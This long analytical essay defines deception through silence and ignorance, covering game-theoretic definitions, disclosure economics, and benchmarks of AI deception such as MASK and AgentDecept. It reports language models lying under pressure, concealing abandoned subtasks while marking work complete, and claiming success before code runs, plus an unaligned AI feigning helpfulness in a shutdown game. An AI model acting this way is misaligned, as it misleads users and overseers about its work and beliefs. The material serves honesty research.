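A third baseline is what would have happened if the accused had done nothing. Chisholm and Feehan use something like it when they describe a deceiver who keeps someone in a false belief that she would have given up "but for the act". On this baseline, Felix has deprived Nora of knowledge of the employer's decision, but the neighbour hasn't deprived her of anything. That seems closest to the complaint she would make. The baseline works less well if another flatmate would have burned the letter anyway, because Felix's act then made no difference to what she knew. It would also clear a garage inspector who doesn't examine a car's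 brakes, because his conduct matches the baseline.

### The empty doormat

So far Nora has had no view about the post. Suppose instead that she looks at the doormat on Friday, finds it empty and concludes that her employer hasn't written yet. That is false, and Felix knows it. He can therefore deceive her in the traditional sense, though about the letter and not the job. Some definitions in the encyclopedia also require the deceiver to produce the evidence for the false belief. Felix meets this requirement too, because he is the reason the doormat is empty.

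Felix might protest that he never meant Nora to believe anything and only wanted to stop her reading the letter. But if she knew that a letter had come and that he had burned it, she would ring her employer and ask. His plan works only if she falsely believes there is nothing to ask about yet. Most people who burn someone else's letter unread probably rely on ordinary deception of this kind. Felix could keep a flatmate in the dark without deceiving her only if she never thought about the post, or if she knew what had happened to the letter and couldn't do anything about it.

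The measure of expected surprise gives the same result for the letter. Suppose Nora gives the letter a 0.5 chance of having come before she looks at the doormat, and only a 0.1 chance afterwards. Felix knows that it came, so the surprise he expects rises from 1 bit to 3.3 bits. Her probability that the job is moving may not change. But if she knows that the employer writes first to the people who are moving, the empty doormat will reassure her, and Felix will have misled her about the job as well.

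This depends on using Nora's own probabilities. Skyrms and Birch instead use objective probabilities, which depend on how the sender really behaves. If Felix burns every such letter, an empty doormat is no evidence that none came, even if Nora takes it as evidence. Their measure therefore doesn't capture her mistake about the letter.

Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because at an equilibrium Nora acts as though she knows that Felix burns her letters. Suppose she can ring her employer to learn its decision. Ringing reduces her utility by 0.1, but knowing the decision adds 0.6, so she rings whenever no letter reaches her and makes the right choice about the lease. Felix can't influence that choice by burning or delivering the letter, so he has no incentive to deceive her. But if Nora trusts him, she doesn't ring, and she renews the lease on a flat that she may soon have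 to leave. Carson and Mahon would not call it deception merely to keep her from reading the letter, but they could agree that Felix has deceived her about whether it came.

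## A mistaken umpire and a confident guesser: what the signaller believes

Felix knew that a letter had come, but not what was in it. Whether his ignorance of the contents should count in his favour depends on what a definition requires the deceiver to believe. The 2022 definition required nothing. A year later, in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward and colleagues changed course and added both belief and intention. They started from the looser version of Carson's definition. In their own version, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

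1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

These conditions apply to a single occasion, whereas the 2022 definition applied to a policy. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the full-length paper they wrote with Tom Everitt, adds experiments with language models and criteria for spotting deception in a game's diagram.

The third condition requires only that S lack the belief φ. Michael meets it because he vouched for the bridge without having a view of his own.

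### Belief and intention as behaviour

Ward and colleagues defined both terms by what an agent does. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false.

Their main example has the same structure as the shutdown game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. Strong signallers prefer to defend and weak ones prefer to retreat. A signaller gets 1 for doing what it prefers and 2 for not being attacked. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

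At one equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target never attacks, because it would attack only a signaller that retreated. The target would also hold back if it knew the signaller was strong, and would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, and by the test it believes this. This belief is false one time in ten. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not respond to its strength, and by the same test it does not believe that it is strong.

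An agent intends to bring about an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently if the outcome had been certain anyway. A weak signaller that was certain to escape attack would retreat and get 3 instead of defending and getting 2. It defends to prevent the attack, so it deceives the target about its strength.

The intention condition removes some of the stranger verdicts of 2022. The AI in the vault would give its coordinates regardless of the human's answer, and the inspector would save his 0.01 regardless of what the buyer did. Neither intends to bring about the other party's decision, so neither deceives. Ward and colleagues also use the condition to show that a submarine does not deceive when it honestly reports a minefield's position to another submarine that misreads the message because of noise.

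Under the third condition, a tennis umpire who makes an honest mistake does not deceive the player. His view of each ball is 99 per cent accurate. One ball lands out, but he sees it as in and calls it in. He means the player to accept the call, and she now has a false belief. But he would have called the ball out if he had known it was out, so he believes his own call.

Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which means acting as though it were certain. Ward and colleagues deliberately equate the two, arguing that acceptance is what matters among agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This causes a problem when people act on a risk. If the street vendor stocks no umbrellas, the commuter carries hers every day, although the probability of rain is only 0.3. She would do the same if she knew it was going to rain, and would leave the umbrella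 at home if she knew it was not. By the test, she believes every morning that it will rain, even though she would say, if asked, that it probably won't. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not identify an agent's beliefs, and that all-or-nothing belief may be less precise than a continuous measure.

### The blocked report again

The short 2023 paper does not return to the AI that blocks an intelligence report it cannot read. This section applies the paper's three conditions to that case. The prior probability of an attack is 0.3, the AI blocks every report, and the human never launches. Let φ be the proposition that no attack is coming, and suppose that an attack is coming.

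The second condition is met. The human holds fire, as she would if she knew that no attack was coming, and she would launch if she knew that one was. So she believes φ, and φ is false. She still puts the probability of an attack at 0.3, but this doesn't affect the result of the test because she acts on the more likely possibility. Nora renews the lease, so by the same reasoning she believes that her job is staying.

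The third condition also holds, because the AI does not believe φ. To believe φ, it would have to act as though it had seen an all-clear, and act differently if it had seen a warning. It would block if it saw a warning, but if it saw an all-clear, blocking and delivering would serve it equally well. If it would block then too, its behaviour does not respond to φ. If it would deliver, it is not acting as though it had seen an all-clear, because it actually blocks.

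Whether the first condition is met depends on its wording. If the human were certain to hold fire, the AI would get 1 whether it blocked or delivered, so it is not clear that it *would* have acted differently. But Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain intention more loosely, in terms of whether the agent would mind choosing an alternative. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, similarly summarise the full paper's test as requiring only that the alternative become equally good. On that reading the AI intends her to hold fire. With the small bonus of 0.01 for each delivered report, the condition is met on either reading, because an AI that was certain there would be no launch would then deliver.

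Read literally, the 2023 definition implies that the AI deceives the human on the 30 per cent of occasions when an attack is coming. In 2022, Ward and colleagues had expected a definition based on honesty to exclude this pattern, because the AI has not observed the information it denies her. The 2023 definition does not exclude it. Under that definition, the umpire does not deceive, because he holds a mistaken belief, but the AI does, because having no belief about φ is one way of not believing φ.

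Requiring the signaller to believe that φ is false, the obvious repair, works badly when belief is defined by behaviour. A signaller that hides a fact perfectly behaves the same way whatever the fact is, so its behaviour cannot show what it knows. The signaller in the war game, for example, defends whether it is strong or weak, so nothing in its behaviour shows that it believes itself weak. The stricter condition would therefore not count Ward and colleagues' own example of a deceiver as deceptive, nor an AI that reads every report and blocks them all.

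The repair can also wrongly classify an AI as deceptive. This happens with the AI that cannot read if we add the bonus of 0.01 and keep the human's policy fixed. If this AI could see an all-clear, it would deliver it for the bonus, and if it could see a warning, it would block it. Since it blocks, it acts as though it had seen a warning. By the test, it believes an attack is coming, just as the commuter believes it will rain.

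A third option is to require that the signaller has observed whether φ is true. In the diagram of a game, an arrow then runs from the fact to the signaller's decision.

| Signaller | Does not believe φ | Believes φ is false, judged by behaviour | Has observed whether φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller that always defends | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that reads and blocks every report | Yes | No | Yes |
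| AI that cannot read and blocks every report | Yes | Depends on a tie; yes with the bonus | No |
| Umpire who makes an honest mistake | No | No | No |

Only the last column separates the two AIs in the way that the 2022 remark intended, but it is too strict. By that criterion, a corrupt umpire who sees a ball land out and calls it in would not count as deceiving either, because he has not observed where the ball landed, only a view of it that is 99 per cent accurate. A better test would be whether the signaller has evidence about the fact beyond what the target has. The corrupt umpire has such evidence, but the AI that cannot read has only the prior, which the human also knows.

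One could instead require the target to be more confident before counting it as believing something. If belief required a confidence of at least 0.8, the target in the war game would still believe that the signaller was strong, but the human with a prior of 0.3 would not believe that no attack was coming. The AI would then not count as deceiving the human, but neither would an AI that had read the warning and blocked everything. If the prior were 0.1, both would count as deceiving the human whenever an attack came. So a threshold does not distinguish the ignorant signaller from the informed one.

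The choice of condition affects what a safety method permits. Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first trains it as though its action could not affect the target. The second, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only if an exhaustive check finds no situation in which the new policy deceives. Both methods produced an honest signaller in the war game. In a second game, the target bets on one of three numbers, and the signaller, which can see the right one, gains only through the bet. It usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. Shielding produced the best honest policy in this game too. The first method taught the signaller nothing, because the signaller could gain only by affecting the target's bet, and the method trained it as though it could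 not.

The report game resembles the second of these, since the AI's whole utility depends on what the human does. Training by the first method would leave the AI indifferent between blocking and delivering. A shield that started from "always deliver" would keep the reports coming, provided that it used the literal 2023 conditions. If its check also required that the AI had observed the report's contents, it would pass the policy of blocking everything. (The experiments used tiny games in which the target never changed its policy, so they show only that the method can work in principle.)

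### An umpire who did not see the ball

The mistaken umpire saw the ball. Suppose instead that players sometimes block his view, so that he fails to see one close ball in ten. Sixty per cent of close balls are in, so he calls all the unseen ones "in", in his usual firm voice.

By the behavioural test, the guessing umpire believes these calls, because he would have called the ball out if he had known that it was out. If a call is wrong, he has not deceived the player about the ball under the third condition, and neither has the umpire who misjudged what he saw. The third condition does not excuse an umpire who favours the home player and would call the ball in whatever he had seen. His call does not depend on where the ball landed, so he does not believe it.

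The honest guesser doesn't know where the ball landed, but he does know that he didn't see it, and he hides this from the player. Suppose every challenge loses her 0.2 and a successful one gains her 1. About 7 per cent of his "in" calls on close balls are wrong, counting both seen and unseen balls, so challenging them isn't worthwhile. If she knew that he had missed this one, the chance of an error would be 40 per cent, and a challenge would gain her 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average. She therefore acts as though he had seen the ball. He knows that he didn't, and if he sounds confident in order to avoid a challenge, he meets all three conditions and has deceived her about his own ignorance, even if the ball was in.

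The 2022 definition fails to cover this case. It applies only if the umpire's calls would not influence her at all once she knew which balls he had seen, but they would still affect when she challenges.

In philosophy, speaking without caring whether what one says is true is called bullshit. Heidenreich (2016) takes the notion from Harry Frankfurt in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, a review of attempts to define dishonesty in logic. On this account, a bullshitter believes neither that a statement is true nor that it is false. Heidenreich's example is an estate agent who stresses how happy the previous tenants were, although he never knew them.

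Chiaki Sakama and his co-authors wrote several of these notions as formulas. Let C(p) mean that the speaker tells the listener p, B(p) that the speaker believes p, and I(p) that the speaker intends the listener to believe p. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Then

- lying is C(p) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ I(p),
- intentional bullshit is C(p) ∧ ¬B(p) ∧ ¬B(¬p) ∧ I(p), and
- withholding information is ¬C(¬p) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ I(p).

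The second formula differs from the first only in what the speaker believes, and the third only in what the speaker says. That leaves one combination.

| The speaker intends the listener to believe p, and | believes p is false | has no belief about p |
|---|---|---|
| says p | Lie | Bullshit |
| does not say that p is false | Withholding | – |

Someone who burns an unread letter belongs in the empty cell. So do many innocent people, such as anyone who knows nothing about a matter, says nothing and hopes that others will think well of it. To pick out Felix, the formula would need a further term for his keeping Nora from learning that p is false.

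Logicians have such a term. Sakama and Martin Caminada used it to write out eight forms of deception, following Chisholm and Feehan's classification. The forms differ in whether the deceiver causes a belief or lets one continue, and in whether he speaks or stays silent. Unlike Chisholm and Feehan's own definition, all eight require the deceiver to believe that p is false. Babak Firozabadi and his co-authors offered a more lenient version, in which it is enough to bring about a belief in p in someone else without believing p oneself. That covers Michael and the bridge, but it covers Felix only if Nora's reliance on her old view counts as a belief that he brought about.

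Sakama also described a dishonest agent in terms of its set of beliefs, K. The agent lies if it adds to K something that K implies is false. It bullshits if it adds only things that K leaves open, and it withholds if it removes part of K and adds nothing. He recommended that agents prefer withholding to bullshit and bullshit to lies. An AI that has never read a report has nothing about the report's contents in K to remove, so blocking the report leaves the AI's account of the matter exactly in line with its beliefs.

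### Who counts as knowing in tests of AI systems

Tests of language models raise the same question, since a model's false statement may be a lie, a mistake or a guess. *The MASK Benchmark* compares a model's statements with and without pressure to misstate the facts. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The testers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts this belief, whether or not the belief is true.

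The researchers tested 30 models in early 2025. Of the ten they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 per cent. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 84 per cent of cases.

If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark treats it as having no belief, so none of its statements can count as lies. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model that invents a statistic with no knowledge of the subject therefore scores as well on that example as one that tells the truth. The benchmark also does not count omissions. These are reasonable choices for a test of lying, but they allow a model to score highly while producing a great deal of bullshit.

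They also complicate one of the main findings, that models trained with more computing power are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.6. Larger models give consistent answers more often, so more of their false statements qualify as lies, which could account for part of the correlation.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK does not elicit beliefs in some examples because the prompt has just given the model the facts. The other examples depend on the elicited belief, and methods for improving honesty aim to bring the model's statements into line with it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it was answering raised its honesty score on MASK from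 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent. Such a change can make a model report what it believes more often, but it cannot supply a belief that the model lacks.

The way a test awards marks can itself teach a model to guess. Suppose a model knows 70 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, it gets 76 on average by guessing and 70 by admitting what it doesn't know. If a wrong answer costs 1, guessing brings it down to 70 + 6 − 24 = 52. In general, when a wrong answer costs c, a guess that is right with probability q is worth

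q − c(1 − q),

which is more than an admission of ignorance earns only if q is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough.

Under the 2023 definition, the resulting guesses would not count as deception if the model's only goal is to earn marks. It would guess regardless of what users did with the answers, so it does not intend to bring about their decisions. If training instead rewarded the model whenever users acted on its answers, a confident tone would be a means of getting them to act, and the model would be in the same position as the umpire who wants to avoid a challenge. The guesses would mislead users in the same way in both cases.

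Starace and colleagues are stricter about ignorance. They adapt the 2023 definition to algorithms by asking whether an algorithm operates as though φ were true. Uncertainty, negligence and wilful ignorance make it hard to tell persuasion from deception in people, but Starace and colleagues think these difficulties disappear for algorithms, because a developer decides what the algorithm operates on. In their view, a developer who builds a system to promote φ without encoding φ as true is responsible for that choice. This is plausible for a game character whose designer wrote it to mislead players. It is less convincing for a trained language model, since nobody decides item by item what it represents as true, and Starace and colleagues stress in the same paper that models can come to deceive without being designed to.

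*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent benchmark, assesses omissions against what the agent knew. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and online shopping. The 257 tasks came in 477 versions, each with some source of pressure, such as a conflicting order from a superior, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. A language model acting as judge then checked the agent's reports to the user against a record of what the agent had seen and done.

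The judge looks for three kinds of deception. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem the agent has already observed. Concealment is omitting a material fact the agent already knew from a report that implies completeness or should have disclosed it. The judge has to follow the order of events to establish what the agent knew. If an agent runs code in one turn, the result counts as known only from the next turn. A fact the agent never retrieved from a database does not count as known. An agent that trusts a corrupted file without reason for suspicion has not deceived anyone.

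Falsification does not require this prior knowledge. An agent may announce success in the same message as the code meant to achieve it, before it knows whether the code will work. If the code fails and the agent never corrects the claim, the judge can count the claim as falsification, although the judge is also instructed to separate misleading behaviour from innocent error. MASK would not count an assertion as dishonest if the speaker had no settled belief, but *AgentDecept* can still count it as falsification.

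| Model | Deceptive, among runs with a clear verdict | Classified as concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 18 of 109 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 15 of 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% | 11 of 60 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.2% | 1 of 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% | 14 of 58 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% | 5 of 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.2% | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 0 of 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | – |

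Concealment makes up 69 of the 414 cases that the judge could classify, and falsification nearly all the rest. In one case of concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add songs to a playlist and remove others. It abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. The comparison between models is rough because the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and it reached a clear verdict on 99 per cent of Claude Opus 5's runs but only 85 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. The low share of concealment may partly reflect the rules, which require proof of earlier knowledge for concealment but not for falsification.

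It would be useful to confirm what a model knew by examining its internal activity, and Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this. They fed finished transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained simple detectors on its internal activity. At a threshold that raised a false alarm on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the detector for falsification caught 57 per cent of the Gemini runs that contained it. But 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in this test involved falsification, so the test provides little evidence about concealment. The activity also came from a different model reading the transcript afterwards, so it cannot show what the original agent knew when it wrote its report.

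Under these rules, an agent that deletes an unopened email cannot be concealing what the email said. But it knows that it deleted the email, so omitting the deletion from a report that implies completeness would be concealment. If it tells the user that it deleted the email unread, it has disclosed the limitation and meets the rules, although the user still doesn't know what the email said. An agent that avoids opening a folder of complaints and then reports that it found none is in much the same position as the unsighted umpire. It knows that it never looked, even though it can't disclose complaints it never read.

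## A firm that may have no news to report

An agent that burns a letter or skips a folder stays silent, and so does an agent that has nothing to tell. Concealment would rarely work if the other person could tell them apart. Economists have studied this problem in firms that may or may not know something about their own products.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news* (1981) are the usual starting points for games in which a seller can keep quiet but cannot make false claims. In both, buyers know that the seller is informed. Milgrom concluded that buyers expect any product information the seller withholds to be unfavourable.

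Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. The firm knows the value and can either prove it for free or say nothing. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect the product to be worth on average.

If no firm disclosed anything, every product would sell for 1/2. Firms with products worth more would do better to prove it. Only firms below 1/2 would then stay silent, and since their products are worth 1/4 on average, buyers would pay 1/4. But at that price, the firms between 1/4 and 1/2 would do better to disclose too. The average among the silent firms would then fall to 1/8, and so on. This argument is known as unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents it one firm at a time, with the best disclosing first, then the second best.

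Nobody has to go through these rounds in practice. If buyers paid some price x above 0 for a silent firm's product, the firms that stayed silent would be those whose products were worth less than x. Those products would be worth only x/2 on average, so buyers would be paying too much. The only price at which buyers don't overpay is 0, and at that price every firm except the worst discloses.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

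In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye changed one assumption, allowing that the firm may have learned nothing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) credits the resulting model to Dye and to a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. Unlike the seller who chose not to inspect his brakes, the firm in the version below is informed or uninformed by chance. If it is uninformed, it cannot prove it.

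Suppose a firm knows its product's true value with probability 0.75. An informed firm can disclose the value and sell at that price, or say nothing and sell at the price buyers pay a silent firm. Every silent firm gets the same price, so an informed firm does best to disclose any value above some threshold and conceal any value below it, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains.

Call the threshold t. The silent firms include the quarter that know nothing, whose products average 1/2, and a further 0.75t that are hiding values between 0 and t, which average t/2. Buyers therefore pay

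(0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t).

A firm worth exactly t must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this price has to equal t. Multiplying out gives 3t² + 2t − 1 = 0, or (3t − 1)(t + 1) = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is t = 1/3.

The rounds of disclosure show why the unravelling stops. In each round, firms worth more than buyers currently pay for a silent firm disclose, and buyers then recalculate what the remaining silent firms are worth.

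| | Price of silence if every firm is informed | Price of silence if three in four are informed |
|---|---|---|
| No firm discloses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one round | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| After two rounds | 0.125 | 0.334 |
| After three rounds | 0.0625 | 0.333 |
| In the end | 0 | 1/3 |

Uninformed firms stay silent because they have nothing to disclose. Their products are worth 1/2 on average, which keeps the price of a silent firm's product from falling as far as it otherwise would. Firms with bad news benefit from staying silent too, because buyers can't tell them apart from uninformed firms.

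At the threshold of 1/3, a quarter of all firms are concealing and a quarter know nothing, so a buyer who accuses a silent firm of hiding something is right half the time. The concealed products are worth 1/6 on average and sell for 1/3, so the firms hiding them gain 1/6 on average. The uninformed firms' products are worth 1/2 on average and also sell for 1/3, so these firms lose 1/6. Buyers break even because they pay what silent firms' products are worth on average, so the concealers' gain comes entirely from the uninformed firms.

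If the threshold were higher, more of the silent firms would be hiding something, which would lower the price of a silent firm, but the values they hid would be higher, which would raise it. If firms were more likely to be informed and the threshold stayed the same, the price would only fall, because silence would then be more likely to mean concealment, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* shows.

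The example can be solved for any probability q that a firm is informed. Let s be the square root of 1 − q. The threshold is then s/(1 + s), a share s of all firms are silent, and a share s of the silent firms know nothing. When q is 0.99, s is 0.1. One firm in a hundred is uninformed, but ten in a hundred are silent, because nine informed firms are hiding values below about 0.09. Buyers also pay a silent firm about 0.09, so the uninformed firm gets that price for a product worth 1/2 on average. This price falls further as uninformed firms become rarer.

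All this depends on firms being unable to prove their ignorance. If the uninformed firms could prove that they knew nothing, they would do so and sell for 1/2. The remaining silent firms would all be concealers, and the unravelling would start again. A garage with no ramp or instruments can prove its ignorance by letting the buyer look round, but a garage with a ramp would find it much harder to prove that nobody used it.

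### One policy, two kinds of silence

The truthfulness criterion applies to this market, with the price as the target's action. Buyers set the price, so the firm cannot influence it once they can see the value. Disclosing everything it knew would leave the firm worse off and change what buyers paid, so the firm has an incentive to signal the value. It also has an incentive to deceive, because buyers pay 1/3 for a silent firm's product, which may be worth anything from 0 to 1.

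As in the shutdown game, the criterion applies to the policy, which here is to disclose values above 1/3 and otherwise say nothing. An uninformed firm and a firm hiding a value of 0.1 both follow this policy, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the uninformed firm's silence, taken by itself, is deceptive.

A more serious difficulty arises if the firm is completely candid. Suppose a law fines firms for hiding results, and the fine is large enough to make every informed firm disclose. Silence then means only that a firm knows nothing, and buyers rightly pay 1/2 for its product. Hiding low values would leave the firm worse off and would change the price buyers pay when a firm is silent, so the firm still has an incentive to influence buyers. It also still has an incentive to deceive them, because they pay 1/2 for uninformed firms' products, most of which are worth some other amount. This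 verdict is unfair because the firm has told buyers everything it knows, and the neighbour who brought Nora an imperfect forecast received the same one.

As with the forecast, one fix is to change what V stands for. Here it would stand for what the firm has observed, which is either a value or nothing. The candid firm's policy is then truthful, and the concealing firm's is not. But with this change, the AI that blocks an intelligence report it can't read would not count as untruthful either, because it has observed nothing about an attack.

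It is better to define V as whatever the signaller could have passed on, whether or not it had looked. For the firm, V is the value if it has one and nothing otherwise. For the AI, V is what the report predicts. Under this definition, the candid firm is truthful, while the firm that hides low values and the AI that blocks unread reports both have an incentive to deceive.

### Further from the truth than another message

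In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

He makes "further from the truth" exact. Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. When the true state is θ, m is deceptive if there is another message n, which leaves θ some probability, such that

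μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p)ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives θ no probability at all. In other words, the beliefs after m are a blend of the beliefs after n and something certainly wrong. Suppose that a product is fair, that one message would leave the buyer split evenly between fair and bad, and that another leaves her giving a third each to good, fair and bad. The second message is deceptive. Her beliefs after it are two parts of what the first would have produced to one part of certainty that the product is good.

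Sobel rejected two simpler tests. Almost nothing would count as deception if the receiver had to rule out the truth completely, and too much would count if she only had to be less than certain of it. Under his own test, partial disclosure can count as deception even when it leaves the receiver better informed than she was before, provided that the sender could have disclosed everything. He would therefore agree with Skyrms about the amphibious female if she could have sent another signal that would have identified her.

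Judging deception by comparison with the prior reverses the verdicts in Dye's market. A firm hiding a value of 0.1 moves the price from 1/2 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth, and the same holds for every other concealer. A firm that knows nothing about its product, which happens to be worth 0.8, moves the price further from the truth by saying nothing. By this standard, the uninformed firm misleads buyers and the concealers inform them. Sobel's test correctly classifies the concealer's silence as deceptive, because the firm could have proved its value of 0.1, but not the silence of the uninformed firm, which had no other message to send.

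Sobel uses a market of this kind as an example. In his sense of the word, revealing only part of the truth in a disclosure game is deceptive when full disclosure is possible. Yet partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium if the receiver can't be sure that the sender is informed, so deception can occur even when buyers reason perfectly.

His definition applies to each occasion separately. In the shutdown game, an unaligned AI that helps is deceiving the human, because refusing would have revealed that it was unaligned. But an aligned AI that helps is not deceiving her, because refusing would have wrongly convinced her that it was unaligned.

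Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formal condition includes no motive. Under that condition, the AI in the vault deceives the human by answering in coordinates, since a plain answer would have told her where the diamond was. Sobel calls deceptive behaviour a bluff when the sender would abandon it if the receiver already knew the truth. The unaligned AI's help is a bluff, but the coordinates aren't, because the AI would give them even if she already knew where the diamond was.

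### A sender without the information

Sobel's basic model assumes that the sender knows the true state. He later allows for a sender with imprecise information, and extends his definition of lying to this case by treating statements as descriptions of what the sender observed. He does not work out the same extension for deception, which could be done in more than one way.

In the example of the AI that blocks an intelligence report it cannot read, the human starts with a probability of 0.3 that there will be an attack. Delivering the report would raise that probability to 1 if the report predicts an attack and lower it to 0 if the report gives the all-clear. Judged against the true state, blocking the report is deceptive in both cases, even though the AI can't tell which case it is in.

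But on this version, the neighbour also deceives Nora if he delivers a forecast that turns out to be wrong, even though it was the best evidence there was. A wrong forecast leaves her further from the truth than if he had burned it. If her job is moving and the forecast predicts that it will stay, the probability she gives to a move falls from 0.3 to about 0.1.

The alternative is to judge a message by the effect the sender can expect it to have. When noise may garble a message, Sobel averages the beliefs that the receiver might end up with. If we do the same for the unread report, the average belief after delivery is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The average after blocking is also 0.3, so blocking isn't deceptive. The neighbour isn't deceptive under this test either, but for a poor reason. As long as the receiver reasons correctly, an ignorant sender's expectation of her average belief always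 equals the prior. Under this test, a sender that knows no more than the receiver could never deceive her about the fact, however much information it destroyed.

Averaging her beliefs hides whether she will be certain either way or stay unsure. Expected surprise, the measure used for Felix's letter, shows the difference. It is 0.88 bits for the human who gets no report and 0 for the human who gets one. Nora's prior is also 0.3, so her expected surprise would stay at 0.88 bits if the forecast were burned and fall to about 0.65 if it were delivered. One could therefore call a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would leave the receiver with a lower expected surprise, given what the sender knows.

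| Is this deceptive? | Judged against the true state | Judged by average beliefs | Judged by expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed firm hides a low value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uninformed firm says nothing | No | No | No |
| AI reads a report and blocks it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI blocks a report it cannot read | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neighbour delivers a sealed forecast that is wrong | Yes | No | No |

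The last column matches most people's sense of who has withheld something. It also explains why an ignorant firm and an ignorant AI can deserve to be judged differently, since only the AI had something to disclose.

Felix deceives Nora by this test, because it compares burning the letter with delivering it and not with her earlier beliefs.

The new test can class bystanders as deceivers, however. Sobel's definition ignores what a message costs the sender, and he counts not revealing the truth as deception even when revealing it would be expensive. If inspecting the brakes and reporting the result counts as an available message, then everyone who walks past the garage without doing so deceives the buyer, however expensive the inspection would be.

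### How people read silence

These definitions mostly assume a receiver who understands the sender's policy, but experiments suggest that many people read silence too favourably. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which an informed sender could disclose or withhold a fact. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Senders who expected receivers to be more trusting withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

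*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes the receivers' mistake as partly ignoring the link between what the sender knows and whether the sender discloses it. The receivers misjudged the senders' strategy, and the senders took advantage of this. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, report that earlier research also found receivers too trusting, which stops the unravelling.

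Firms can exploit the same weakness with vague statements. *Spin Doctors* let senders disclose any range of values that contained the true one. A firm whose product was worth 0.4 could truthfully say it was worth between 0.4 and 1. A sceptical buyer would infer 0.4, because a better firm would have named a higher minimum, but a naive buyer might guess the midpoint, 0.7. Senders did choose ranges that set them apart from worse types and were vague at the top, and these ranges systematically misled some receivers. When senders had to be precise, they disclosed less.

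Trust is easy to overestimate in these games when every sender is informed. The right response to silence is then close to the lowest possible guess, so a receiver who guesses carelessly will usually guess too high and look trusting. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the results of Jin and colleagues, because the beliefs that receivers stated were also too optimistic and were strongly related to what the receivers did.

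When some sellers are uninformed, buyers can trust silence too much or too little. King and Wallin (1991) studied this setting in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*. In the example where three in four firms are informed, the right price for a silent firm is 1/3. Buyers who took every silent firm to be uninformed would pay 1/2, while buyers who applied the unravelling argument as if every firm were informed would pay 0. Informed firms would adjust their disclosure threshold to whatever price buyers paid.

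| What buyers pay for silence | Average worth of silent firms' products | An uninformed firm's average gain | A concealing firm's average gain | Buyers' gain per silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

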